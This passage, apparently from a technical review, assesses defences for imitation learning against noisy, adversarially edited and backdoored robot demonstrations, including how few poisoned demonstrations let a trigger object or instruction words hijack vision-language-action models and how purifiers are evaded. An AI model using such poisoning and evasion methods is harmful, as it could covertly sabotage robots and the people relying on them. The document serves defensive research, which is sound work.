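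A strategy that works for a person may also be unreliable for a robot. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) trains a classifier on the robot's own successful and failed attempts, then uses it to filter the demonstrations. This raised the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points over training on all the demonstrations. The method deletes data and needs trials on the robot, but the gain shows how much mixed strategies can lower the success rate.

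### DP-IL on ten human trajectories

Wang and colleagues took ten recordings from RoboTurk, a crowdsourcing platform for robot demonstrations. In the simulated task, a robot arm has to move a nut close to a peg, without gripping the nut or fitting it onto the peg. The recordings have 500 to 511 steps each, and their total rewards range from 81 to 318. The researchers treated the two recordings with rewards above 300 as trusted and the other eight as suspect, so the diffusion model learned from only about 1,000 state-action pairs.

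The reward is higher when the nut is closer to the peg, and it adds up over the episode. A slow but accurate demonstrator could therefore score poorly, so a low total does not prove that the individual actions were bad.

Wang and colleagues tested each method over 50 rollouts (attempts by the trained policy), so a success rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/50).

| Method | Successes out of 50 | Success rate | Standard error |
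|---|---|---|---|
| BCND | 28 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Plain BC | 38 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| DWBC, which weights data by similarity to the trusted set | 41 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Purified BC | 43 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

Purified BC beat plain BC by 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.08 on the difference. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.25, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or with none. Purified BC led DWBC by only two rollouts, which is too few to show a difference. BCND is the only method whose deficit is clearly larger than chance would explain.

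These errors reflect only chance variation in the test episodes. Retraining the same method with another random seed could also change its score, and Wang and colleagues do not report how much scores vary across training runs for this task. Even without that variation, reliably detecting a true difference between 0.76 and 0.86 would take about 240 rollouts per policy, which is feasible in a simulator.

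The purified score is also the best of the scores from four purification strengths. Wang and colleagues then repeated the test with only the four worst or the four best of the suspect recordings.

| Suspect recordings | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Four worst (rewards 81 to 120) | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
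| Four best (rewards 180 to 276) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

With all eight recordings, purification worked best at step 3, which adds noise of only about 0.02. At steps 5 and 10, the ends of the range that Wang and colleagues recommend for simple tasks, the purified clone did no better than plain BC.

The best step was 5 for the worst recordings and 1 for the best ones. This fits the theory that larger errors need stronger purification, but the evidence for the shift is weak. With the best recordings, the results from step 1 to step 10 differ by at most three rollouts. With the worst, the rise from 0.60 to 0.80 is a little over two standard errors, but step 5 was again chosen as the best of several settings. The harm from excessive purification is much clearer, as success with the best recordings fell from 0.82 to 0.52 at step 30.

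Neither half includes a result without purification, but step 1 is close to one because it adds noise of only about 0.01. At step 1, the policy trained without the four worst recordings scored 0.82, two rollouts below the best result with all eight. Deleting the worst recordings and barely changing the rest may have worked as well as repairing all of them.

### Counter-BC: adjusting actions during training

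Sagheb and Losey's method, Counter-BC, needs no trusted set. It assumes that all the demonstrators are trying to show the same underlying policy, and that their errors make it look more complicated than it is. For each recorded action a, the method considers a set C(s, a) of alternatives within a radius Δ, which the person might have meant instead. The loss is

L(θ) = − Σ_(s,a) Σ_{a′ ∈ C(s,a)} R(s, a′) · log π_θ(a′ | s)

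The weight R(s, a′) is the policy's probability for a′, rescaled so that the weights within each set add up to 1. The loss is low when the policy puts most of its probability on any one action in the set, even if nobody demonstrated that action. Neural networks tend to give similar actions in similar states, so training favours a policy that is consistent across neighbouring recordings. With Δ = 0, the method is ordinary BC.

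Suppose the steering log contains both −0.50 and −0.10 as actions at an offset of 1.00. With a radius of 0.4, every action between those values is within the radius of both labels, so the loss at that offset does not favour the correct one. The policy has to learn the correct action from recordings at other offsets. But with a radius that large, the loss can also fail to distinguish policies that can do the task from those that can't. A policy that always moves the car by −0.25 would be within 0.4 of every correct label between offsets of 1.00 and 0, yet it would carry the car past the centre line and out of the lane.

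Sagheb and Losey recommend rescaling actions to a unit sphere and choosing a radius between 0.2 and 0.5, with larger values for less skilled demonstrators. In their tests, too large a radius could make the policy worse than plain BC. The right radius, like the right purification strength, depends on errors the engineer cannot observe directly.

The main robot experiment used air hockey. Twenty people each controlled a real robot arm with a joystick for two minutes, trying to hit a puck across a table. They sometimes missed it or hit it off-centre. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained policies on random samples of 200 to 3,200 state-action pairs, equivalent to 10 to 160 seconds of play. They trained each method ten times at each of five sample sizes, for 50 policies per method.

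On average, Counter-BC hit the puck more often than plain BC, BCND and a method that gives less weight to states with inconsistent demonstrations (p < 0.001 for each comparison). It also took less time per hit. This is much firmer evidence than the RoboTurk test because it covers variation between training runs as well as between trials. But the largest sample contained less than 7 per cent of the roughly 48,000 recorded pairs, and plain BC might catch up with more data if many of the errors cancel out.

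The researchers also drew on an existing set of 300 demonstrations in which six operators of varying skill used a simulated arm to pick up a can and drop it in a bin. Averaged over several dataset sizes, Counter-BC's success rate was 21 per cent higher than plain BC's in relative terms, and 11 per cent higher than BCND's.

Counter-BC cannot handle every feature of human data. If everyone reacts late, the simplest policy near their actions may also react late. If demonstrators pass an obstacle on different sides, the policy will probably use only one side, which is acceptable only when the task does not require both. Demonstrators with different goals are a worse problem, and Sagheb and Losey suggest separating their recordings first.

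### Ambient Diffusion Policy: using poor data at selected noise levels

*Ambient Diffusion Policy* needs a trusted set of demonstrations. Its policy is a diffusion model that generates a block of actions at a time. The model determines the overall plan, such as which way to go round a wall, at high noise levels and the details of the movement at low ones. This is because most of the variation in robot actions is slow, so added noise hides quick, small movements first.

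The policy trains on trusted data at every noise level, but on poor data only above a level t_min, below a level t_max, or both. Jittery recordings of a good route are useful at high noise, where the noise hides the jitter. Recordings of the wrong task can still teach grasping at low noise. To find t_min, an engineer can train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and choose the lowest noise level at which it fails, or try several values.

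The next table compares this method with training on trusted data alone and with co-training, which uses all the data at every noise level but gives the poor data a chosen weight. All three tasks are controlled experiments on particular faults, and a planning program produced the poor paths in the first two.

| Task | Trusted data | Poor data | Trusted data only | Co-training | Selected noise levels |
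|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot in a maze | 50 smooth paths | 5,000 jittery paths | 57.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Robot arm among obstacles | Smooth paths | Jittery paths | 46.0% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| Sorting blocks by colour | 50 correct demonstrations | 200 demonstrations with the colours swapped | 61.0% | 22.7% | 93.3% |

In the maze, the benefit of selective training over co-training was smoother motion. Its average squared acceleration was 31.0, compared with 62.2 for co-training and 31.9 for training on trusted data alone. In block sorting, co-training taught the policy to put most blocks in the wrong bin. With selective training, the policy kept the grasping skill without learning the wrong sorting rule.

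For a fourth task, pushing a T-shaped object, the training data combined 50 demonstrations by human operators with 2,000 computer-planned ones from a simulator with different physics. The method succeeded in 87.0 per cent of trials with one t_min for the whole planned dataset, and in 93.5 per cent with a separate value for each data point. Both results beat the best co-trained policy.

The last two tasks used real robots and poor data from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of 2.4 million robot episodes, many of them recorded by human operators. When the task was clearing objects from a table into a drawer, training on 50 trusted demonstrations alone gave 68.2 per cent task completion. Co-training added 2 to 3 points, and the best selective policy scored 12 points more than co-training. The poor data mattered less with 150 trusted demonstrations, which alone gave 80.1 per cent. When the task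 was stacking blocks, with 35 trusted demonstrations, the selective policies built towers up to 84 per cent taller than those built by policies trained on trusted data alone and 33 per cent taller than those built by co-trained policies.

These two tasks are the closest to human error, but the collection also mixes robots, tasks and settings, so the gains cannot be credited to correcting people's mistakes. Each policy was tested in only 20 trials. If every trial were a complete success or failure, the standard error of the 12-point difference would be about 13 points. Partial credit makes the standard error smaller, but the exact size of the benefit remains uncertain.

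### Does the repair have to come first?

Counter-BC and *Ambient Diffusion Policy* both outperformed training on the raw data without producing a repaired dataset, so a separate purification step is not essential. Neither study compared its method with DP-IL, so they don't show that repairing the data first is worse.

One maze experiment suggests that the two approaches can be nearly equivalent. The researchers trained a policy on only the jittery paths above t_min and only the smooth paths below it. It reached the goal in 99.0 per cent of trials and moved as smoothly as the full method. In effect, this policy forms a noisy version of a jittery path, then removes the remaining noise using what it learned from smooth ones. DP-IL does much the same to a recording. If a purifier treated whole blocks of actions this way and the networks were perfect, a policy trained on its output would choose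 actions with the same probabilities as the maze policy.

The choice of what to repair may therefore matter more than when to repair it. Unlike DP-IL, *Ambient Diffusion Policy* works on blocks of actions and does not change the observed states. A purifier that did the same might do better on human recordings, where errors last for many steps.

In block sorting, by contrast, the plan is wrong but the movements are good. Adding noise and then denoising keeps the coarse plan and replaces the fine detail, so DP-IL would tend to preserve the wrong choice of bin. Training at selected noise levels can instead keep the fine detail and replace the coarse plan.

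Repairing the data first still has a practical advantage, because an engineer can inspect the changes before any robot acts on them. With Counter-BC, the corrections exist only in the trained policy, so an engineer may not notice a mistaken correction until the robot moves.

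## Experiments with adversarially perturbed data

A purifier that handles sensor noise and demonstrators' mistakes may still fail on adversarial edits, because an attacker chooses each edit for the harm it will do. Of the three diffusion purifiers, only *ADG* has results on adversarial edits, and its experiments used offline reinforcement learning instead of behaviour cloning.

### The attack and the recovery after repair

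The experiments used 12 datasets from simulated robots. Six came from three walking tasks in MuJoCo, each with a full dataset and one a tenth the size. Three came from Kitchen, where a robot arm operates appliances, and three from Adroit, where a robot hand opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. In each dataset the researchers corrupted 30 per cent of the time steps, changing either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards together. They set the corruption scale to 1.0, so each number in a state or action could change by at most its own standard deviation across the dataset.

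For random corruption, the researchers drew the changes evenly from that range. For adversarial corruption, they trained a value function (an estimate of future reward for a given state and action) on the clean data and used its gradients to find permitted changes that lowered the estimate. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) uses much the same method.

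The table shows scores before and after repair, averaged over four random seeds. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. Decision Transformer predicts actions from a sequence of past events, while IQL and CQL first learn a value function. RDT and RIQL are versions of Decision Transformer and IQL designed to resist corruption.

| Algorithm | Random, states | Adversarial, states | Random, all elements | Adversarial, all elements |
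|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
| RDT | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 41.7 → 49.3 |
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| CQL | 10.6 → 15.4 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 0.9 → 10.2 | 0.8 → 9.5 |

Repairing the data raised every average score. Decision Transformer improved on all 12 datasets when the states were attacked and on 11 when all elements were attacked, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Individual results are much less certain. On the full Hopper dataset, for example, the score after repair was 55.8, with a standard deviation of 21.2 across the four seeds.

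*ADG* gives numerical clean-data scores only for the three full MuJoCo datasets (38.9 for HalfCheetah, 81.8 for Hopper and 59.9 for Walker2d) and doesn't name the algorithm that achieved them. If they are Decision Transformer's scores, its average ceiling is 60.2, and we can calculate how much of the gap between corrupted-data and clean-data performance the method closes.

| Corruption | Corrupted | Repaired | Gap closed |
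|---|---|---|---|
| Random, states | 42.1 | 58.0 | 88% |
| Adversarial, states | 35.4 | 51.2 | 64% |
| Random, all elements | 44.0 | 49.9 | 36% |
| Adversarial, all elements | 48.6 | 55.2 | 57% |

Hopper accounts for more than half of the gain in the second row. HalfCheetah recovered only 0.8 of the 4.1 points it had lost, and Walker2d ended slightly above its clean score.

### How far the results apply to clones

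Decision Transformer is the closest of the five algorithms to behaviour cloning, because it also learns by predicting the recorded action:

L(θ) = Σ ‖π_θ(h_t, R_t, s_t) − a_t‖²

Here h_t is the recent history and R_t is the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from step t to the end of the episode. Without these two inputs, the loss is BC's squared-error loss.

The history and return-to-go inputs could both change how the policy responds to corruption. A history of up to 20 steps helps the policy rely less on any one corrupted state. The return-to-go lets an engineer specify high-reward behaviour, so the policy can learn from recordings of mixed quality without imitating the worst of them. A behaviour-cloned policy has neither advantage, so the repair results are indirect evidence about BC.

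There is direct evidence of the damage, but not of diffusion repairing it. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of corruption to these datasets and trained BC on them. Their main experiments, shown below, used nine of the 12 datasets. They left out the full MuJoCo ones, for which they report BC results only under random corruption. They also ran a test that corrupted only the rewards. BC ignores rewards, so its score in that test is effectively its clean-data score.

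| What BC learned from | Nine datasets | Adroit only (expert recordings) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean states and actions | 38.9 | 69.7 |
| Random changes to 30% of states | 27.2 | 57.8 |
| Adversarial changes to 30% of states | 31.2 | 60.2 |
| Random changes to 30% of actions | 26.6 | 49.1 |
| Adversarial changes to 30% of actions | 6.3 | 8.4 |

Adversarial edits to the actions nearly destroyed the clone's performance, because they do not cancel out as random errors do. *ADG* did not test its repair on these edits alone, though they hurt clones most. In its one action-only test, which set a random 30 per cent of the actions to zero, repair raised the average on the three full MuJoCo datasets from 8.3 to 36.5. The all-elements attack includes adversarial action edits, but it seems to have been far less damaging than an attack on actions alone. Decision Transformer averaged 47.5 under the all-elements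 attack on the nine shared datasets, whereas the action-only attack by Xu and colleagues cut it to 22.1. One likely reason is that the all-elements attack changes the state and the action at the same time step, so the harmful action is paired with a displaced state and conflicts less with the good labels near the original state.

Down-weighting gave clones little protection from that edit. When Xu and colleagues reduced the weight of actions that the clone predicted badly, its score rose from 6.3 to 12.2, closing 18 per cent of the gap. RDT did much better, scoring 45.3 against 22.1 for the ordinary Decision Transformer. Partway through training, it permanently replaces actions that look like outliers with its own predictions, which is a simple form of purification. RDT also uses down-weighting and two other changes, so the 23-point gain is not due to the replacement alone.

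### Why the attack was not a worst case

Before repair, the algorithms in the *ADG* experiments scored higher under adversarial corruption than under random corruption in seven of ten comparisons. When all elements were corrupted, for example, IQL scored 33.6 under adversarial corruption and 19.0 under random corruption. Because the attack usually did less harm than random noise, these experiments cannot show how the defence would perform against a capable attacker.

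How rewards were corrupted explains part of this. Random corruption replaced each affected reward with a number between −30 and 30, while adversarial corruption only reversed its sign. Decision Transformer uses rewards as an input, so the random version probably hurt it more. Behaviour cloning doesn't use rewards, so neither kind of reward corruption would have affected it.

Rewards cannot explain the results for states, where BC also did slightly better under attack. The edits lowered the estimate of one fixed value function, but neither behaviour cloning nor a Decision Transformer learns from that function. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* describes a more dangerous approach, in which the attacker chooses data for their effect on the learner's training updates.

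The attack was also not tailored to the purifier. It edited states at random time steps, so many of them had normal neighbours and stood out as sudden jumps, which the detector is designed to find. An attacker who knew about the 11-step window could spread a consistent change over a longer period. The paper's theoretical guarantee would not apply to such an attack because it covers only Gaussian noise.

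### Image purifiers against informed attackers

Researchers have tested image purifiers much harder. They usually use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attack change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels. With DiffPure, the image defence on which DP-IL is based, a classifier is about 90 per cent accurate on unaltered photographs, but its measured accuracy on attacked ones has fallen with each better test.

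Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared these tests in *ADBM*. An attack that largely ignores the purifier leaves 81.4 per cent accuracy. The original evaluation by Nie and colleagues, which tried to account for the purifier, gave 71.3 per cent. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned the numerical shortcut behind that figure, and its own procedure gave 51.1 per cent. Li and colleagues lowered accuracy to 45.8 per cent, and more computation did not reduce it further. The strongest attacks trace the effect of every pixel through the whole purifier and average over its random noise. *DiffAttack* (2023) used a different method with a similar result, reducing accuracy from 70.6 to 46.9 per cent.

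Purification still helps against standard attacks. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), one such attack reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to zero, and purification restored it to 65.6 per cent, compared with 69.0 per cent on clean images. However, the attack was not adapted to the purifier, and the history of DiffPure shows that such a small loss can be misleading. Even the widely used AutoAttack benchmark tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, according to *AMRM-Pure* (2026).

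Randomness in the denoising procedure adds only modest protection. When Li and colleagues removed it, accuracy under attack fell from 45.8 to 41.2 per cent, while accuracy on clean images rose from 90.5 to 93.5 per cent. They also found that adding more noise before denoising steadily improved resistance but reduced clean accuracy, so choosing a purification strength still involves a trade-off under informed attack. *TARO* (2026) cites the DiffBreak attack, whose broad, smooth changes can make standard diffusion purification fail.

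Simple transformations do worse still. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studied AI agents reading web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0 per cent when the attacker did not adapt to it and 8.3 per cent when the attacker did. Adding a little noise to the page instead gave 39.6 and 12.1 per cent respectively. The smoothing filters that nearly matched DP-IL on the noisiest Ant recordings are similarly simple, so their success against random noise is no reason to expect them to work against deliberate attacks.

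Keeping the purifier secret may do little to stop attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, 2026) designed attacks against one diffusion purifier and tried them on other defences, including filters and compression. The attacks succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time on average, while changing each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255. The attacker knew the classifier behind the purifier, which makes attacks easier.

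### Perturbations that must survive until training

Unlike DiffPure, demonstration purifiers clean data before training. The closest case with images involves people who add faint patterns to their photographs to stop others from training an image generator on their faces. Anyone who wants to use the photographs can purify them first. Here, the person adding the pattern plays the role of the data poisoner.

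Patterns designed without purification in mind do badly against it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four such methods in *Fragile by Design*, and none still protected the person's identity after purification, even with only ordinary smoothing filters.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, instead designed a pattern to disrupt the purifier itself. The pattern survived representative purification settings and visibly distorted the generator's later output, but it could not change the large structures in the image. The researchers give three reasons why purifiers are hard to attack: purifiers lack the fragile encoder found in many image generators, their parameters stay fixed, and they never regenerate the coarse structure, which denoising determines only at high noise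 levels.

DP-IL trains its diffusion model on trusted recordings, so an attacker who cannot reach those recordings cannot change what the model learns as clean data. DMDR and ADG train their models on the suspect dataset, which gives an attacker a way to corrupt the purifier as well as the demonstrations.

### What carries over to states and actions

Testing a defence against an attacker who ignores it gives little evidence of how it would perform against one who studies it, and this is as true for demonstrations as for images. The size of the effect may differ, because a demonstration contains far fewer numbers than an image, but an attacker may be able to change each one much more.

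In a rough calculation with colour values from −1 to 1, an attacker may change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.063. DiffPure's noise at step 100 has a standard deviation of 0.32, five times as much. But an edit that changes every number by the full 0.063 has a length of 0.063 × √3,072, or about 3.5, which is roughly ten times the noise's standard deviation in the direction of the edit. A state-action pair in Hopper has only 14 numbers, so the same allowance would give a length of 0.23, less than the noise's standard deviation.

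The *ADG* experiments allowed edits of up to one standard deviation per number. On data rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, an edit to all 14 numbers could have a length of 3.7. Relative to the noise at step 100, that is about as large as the image edit. At step 10, which is within the range recommended for DP-IL, the edit would be more than 80 times the noise. Low dimension therefore protects the data only if the defender can rule out large edits, for instance by checking recorded positions against the laws of motion.

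The diffusion model can remove even an edit that is larger than the noise, since it also moves implausible state-action pairs towards clean ones. Demonstrations have an advantage over images here, because a purified photograph can look natural and still fool a classifier. If an expert takes only one action in each state, and the trusted set covers that state well, any pair that looks clean has the right action, so a perfect purifier would leave the attacker little room to do harm.

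Real purifiers have several weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The trusted set may have no examples of some states, so the model must extrapolate there. Where two actions are both right, such as passing an obstacle on either side, an attacker might push similar recordings towards different sides so that the clone averages them. Small, consistent shifts can also be hard to distinguish from the expert's own variation. Most of the 0.05 steering shift, for example, survived gentle purification. Compounding errors could then magnify the effect of what remains, a problem that does not arise for a classifier that labels each photograph separately.

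Li and colleagues note that computing gradients through DiffPure's many steps takes a lot of memory. A purifier for 14 numbers can be a small network, so an informed attack on it would need far less memory. Researchers therefore have little excuse for leaving this attack out of their tests.

### The missing test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a demonstration purifier against an attacker who knows how it works and then trained a cloned policy on the purified demonstrations. Wang and colleagues tested DP-IL without an attacker. Research on dataset poisoning in imitation learning is also recent, and Kalra and colleagues described their 2025 paper as the first study of it. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (2024) found that cloned policies built on diffusion models remain vulnerable to attack despite their randomness, but it altered the policies' inputs during use,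 not the training data.

A useful first experiment would be to purify the action-corrupted datasets of Xu and colleagues and train BC on them, which requires no new attack. BC scores 6.3 when trained on the corrupted data and 38.9 when trained on the clean data, so a clone trained on the purified data would have to score 22.6 to close half the gap.

A full test would then add attackers who know progressively more:

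1. The defender fixes the purifier, the trusted set and the purification strength before seeing any results under attack.
2. The researchers prepare edits of the same maximum size at four levels of knowledge: random changes, an attack on the clone alone, an attack on the clone and a stand-in purifier, and an attack on the actual purifier and trusted set. They try edits to actions, to states and to both.
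3. They train clones on the clean data, the purified clean data, each attacked dataset and its purified version, with several seeds and fresh purification noise each time.
4. They report the gap closed under the most damaging attack, alongside the average.

The fourth level may assume that the attacker knows too much. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned training data with a few verified examples, points out that an attacker usually cannot know which examples the defender will verify. But SAGE's resistance to adaptive attacks is untested. The stand-in purifier at the third level covers the more realistic case.

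An attacker may evade a defence only by making the edits too weak to matter. Training one clone on the attacked data and another on the purified data would reveal this. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for poisoned image-and-text data, offers a model for this comparison. Two of the adapted attacks in its tests achieved little after filtering, and a study that had tried only those would have declared the filter safe. A third reduced the share of poisoned examples that the filter caught from 100 to 12.67 per cent, while the attack's success rate without the filter rose from 26.46 to 33.88 per cent.

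The comparison should also include median-of-means BC, whose guarantee covers arbitrary edits. If this method performed as well as the purified clone under the most damaging attack, a defender would have little reason to train a diffusion model.

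## Attack studies with hidden triggers

A backdoor does no visible damage until its trigger appears, unlike the adversarial edits just described. The evidence on purifying data against backdoors is indirect, coming from attacks on unpurified demonstrations, work on image classification and defences applied to the trained model.

### Correct actions, altered images

Kalra and colleagues attacked behaviour cloning in one task, a simulated racing game. The policy takes a 96 × 96 pixel image as input and outputs one of five actions: accelerate, brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing. The demonstrations came from a program trained by reinforcement learning.

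The attack needed a patch on only 5 per cent of the images in which this expert accelerated, or 2.31 per cent of the dataset, and changed none of the actions. A red patch then made the policy accelerate in 96 per cent of the images that contained it, compared with 31 per cent for a clean policy. A less conspicuous patch of fixed noise worked 80 per cent of the time. Without the patch, the two poisoned policies earned average rewards of 839 and 837, compared with 841 for the clean one, a gap of at most two standard errors.

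The harm depends on when the trigger appears. Kalra and colleagues allowed the attacker 100 triggered steps per drive. Showing the red patch at random moments reduced the average reward only from 833 to 795, since accelerating is often harmless. When the attacker showed it only when the policy strongly favoured a different action, the average fell to −4,732. The standard error of 1,179 over 100 drives implies a standard deviation of almost 12,000, so a minority of disastrous drives probably accounts for much of that average. With the noise patch, the same timing cut the reward by about a third.

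### Why normal performance reveals nothing

More tests without the trigger would not expose the backdoor, because the policy is unlikely to behave much differently when the patch is absent. The published fractions imply that the expert accelerated in about 46 per cent of all images and 45 per cent of those without a patch. So although the patch predicts the action perfectly, its absence gives almost no information about what the expert did.

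The same arithmetic may explain why very heavy poisoning lowers normal reward. Kalra and colleagues found that this reward held up until the patch was on 70 to 80 per cent of the acceleration images, and collapsed at 100 per cent. They suspect unstable training. A simpler explanation is that when every acceleration image has a patch, the policy learns never to accelerate without one. An attacker who needs only 5 per cent has no reason to poison that heavily.

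Some backdoors lower normal performance by a few points, but a defender usually has no clean version of the dataset to compare with. A success rate of 82 per cent could be due to a backdoor or just a hard task.

### Robot models that take images and language

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Engineers usually adapt a ready-made model to a new robot by behaviour cloning on a small set of demonstrations, so a few bad ones can make up a noticeable share of the data.

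In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced five of 500 demonstrations in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The trigger was an ordinary cup. When it was present, the robot ignored its instruction and put the cup on a plate in 86.4 per cent of trials. Without the cup, it completed the instructed task in 95.2 per cent of trials, compared with a published 97.6 per cent for the clean model.

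Five demonstrations were enough because the attacker also controlled the training procedure and had tuned the trigger object's appearance to the model. Huang and colleagues compared their attack with GoBA, which also uses an object as the trigger, and with BackdoorVLA-VT, which adds a cue in the instruction. Both of these rely on ordinary training on a mix of clean and poisoned data. The table shows results averaged over four models and four groups of tasks, with 1 per cent of demonstrations poisoned.

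| | Instructed task succeeds, no trigger | Attacker's task succeeds, trigger present | Instructed task fails, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 91.2% | 0% | 13.2% |
| GoBA | 82.5% | 13.0% | 80.2% |
| BackdoorVLA-VT | 81.6% | 15.5% | 77.8% |
| Attack by Huang and colleagues | 87.4% | 78.2% | 93.4% |

An attacker who can only edit data therefore rarely gets the robot to finish a different task at this poisoning rate, but can make it fail its own task about four times in five. That matters more for purification, which can address only the data. Control over training may also matter less than the table suggests, since in one set of tasks the tuned trigger still achieved 68.8 per cent when Huang and colleagues trained on clean and poisoned data together in the usual way.

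On a real robot arm, adding two poisoned demonstrations to 200 clean ones per task made the robot complete the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and fail the instructed task in 72. Its normal success rate was 60.0 per cent, against 62.5 per cent for the clean model, a difference too small to detect with 80 trials.

The trigger can be in an input other than the image. *State Backdoor* uses the arm's starting position. Poisoning 10 per cent of the data made five models fail in 90 to 98 per cent of triggered trials across five real tasks, while success without the trigger fell by less than 4 percentage points in every case. *TrapVLA* (2026) uses a few words placed before the instruction.

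### Which repairs could reach a trigger

| Trigger | Recorded actions | What the defender would have to repair or check |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch or faint pattern in the image | Correct | The images |
| Ordinary object in the scene | Competent, but for another goal | Whether the demonstration matches its instruction |
| Unusual starting position | Wrong | The actions |
| Extra words in the instruction | Wrong | The instruction text, or the actions |

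DP-IL, DMDR and *ADG* repair lists of numbers such as joint angles and motor commands, so they would not alter a trigger in an image. In the racing game, even a method that repaired actions perfectly would leave the dataset unchanged, because every action is already correct.

State-action repair has more corrupted data to correct in *State Backdoor*, where the trigger is in the joint angles and the actions are wrong. But the right action depends on where the block or the drawer handle is, which only the camera shows, so the repair model would need the images as input. Correcting the actions and keeping the unusual starting position would produce a harmless and perhaps useful demonstration. If the repair moved the starting position back to normal but left the actions wrong, it would teach the robot to fail from normal positions too, though an engineer would at least notice those failures.

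For this attack, a consistency check may be more reliable than repair. The attack changes the action labels of successful runs, so the labels should not match the video, much as a bad label in the steering log does not match the later positions. A recording of a genuine failure would pass this check, but it would fail a second check for whether the demonstration completed its task.

Image purification before training looks more promising for small patches and faint patterns. If the patch disappears from the training images, the policy can't learn to link it to acceleration, and at run time it is just an unfamiliar mark. An ordinary object used as a trigger is much harder to remove. Diffusion purifiers keep the coarse structure of an image, and an image of a cup on a table resembles the clean images they were trained on. Noise strong enough to remove the cup would probably also remove the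 bowl the robot is supposed to pick up.

Outlier detection doesn't solve this problem, because the poisoned demonstrations show a robot competently picking something up and putting it down. Their states and actions would be ordinary inputs to DMDR, and an 11-step window of the kind *ADG* uses would contain smooth motion. Methods that favour the majority action have a further difficulty if no clean demonstration contains the trigger object. The poisoned demonstrations may be only 1 per cent of the data, but they would then be the only examples of what to do when the object appears, and they all show the same response. The guarantee for median-of-means BC does not cover this case either, since it limits only the loss of normal return.

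Detectors that monitor a robot at run time have the same weakness. *TMT* (2026) tested ten of them on tasks that were not used to fit them. One detector, ReDiffuser, caught every triggered run under BadVLA, an attack that disrupts the robot's movements, but only 15 per cent under GoBA, which makes the robot move sensibly towards the wrong goal.

Such a demonstration is flawed because its result does not match the instruction. A person, or a model that compares the final image with the instruction, could detect the mismatch without statistics on the movements. The racing demonstrations would pass that test because they show good driving.

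### Purifying poisoned image datasets

The best evidence that purifying data can remove a backdoor comes from image classification. Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DataElixir*, poisoned 10 per cent of a training set and then tried to turn the poisoned images back into clean ones. Their method trains a classifier on the suspect data, then puts each image through five rounds of adding noise up to diffusion step 150 and denoising. On the standard schedule, that noise has a standard deviation of about 0.46, well above the maximum of 0.17 that Wang and colleagues recommend for demonstrations.

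As the trigger fades from a poisoned image, the classifier's prediction tends to jump from the attacker's class to the true one. The method treats this jump as a sign of poisoning, keeps a purified version of the image and corrects its label. New classifiers trained on the purified CIFAR-10 data were 93.05 per cent accurate, and the trigger worked on them 1.13 per cent of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set with more classes, the trigger worked 0.41 per cent of the time.

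The diffusion model did not have to be trained on the same kind of images. One trained on a large general collection did almost as well, and one trained on celebrity faces still kept the trigger's success rate below 1.5 per cent, though accuracy fell by a few points. A robotics engineer might therefore be able to use a public model instead of a large trusted dataset. *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data* (2023) proposes a related defence, which uses a diffusion model to generate variations of the suspect images and trains on those variations.

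Poisoning the purifier itself is a serious risk. When Zhou and colleagues trained the diffusion model on data containing the same trigger, the trigger worked 99.76 per cent of the time after purification, even though the method had corrected the labels of 85 per cent of the poisoned images. The uncorrected images made up about 1.5 per cent of the dataset, so a defence that misses one poisoned example in seven can fail almost completely. Image versions of DMDR and *ADG*, which train on the suspect dataset, would face this risk. Using a diffusion model from an unrelated source largely avoids it.

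Demonstrations are a harder case for three reasons. The triggers in these tests were digital alterations, such as patches, blended patterns and slight warping, rather than objects in a scene. The detection step relies on labels that jump between a few classes, whereas most robot actions are continuous. In an attack like that of Kalra and colleagues, the labels are already correct, so the detection step may have no jump to find.

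Zhou and colleagues included one attack with correct labels and reduced its success rate to 1.91 per cent. But three rival defences also kept its success rate to 6 per cent or less, so the attack may have been weak. They also report detecting 92.8 per cent of its poisoned images, but they count an image as detected only if its label changes, which is hard to reconcile with labels that were already correct.

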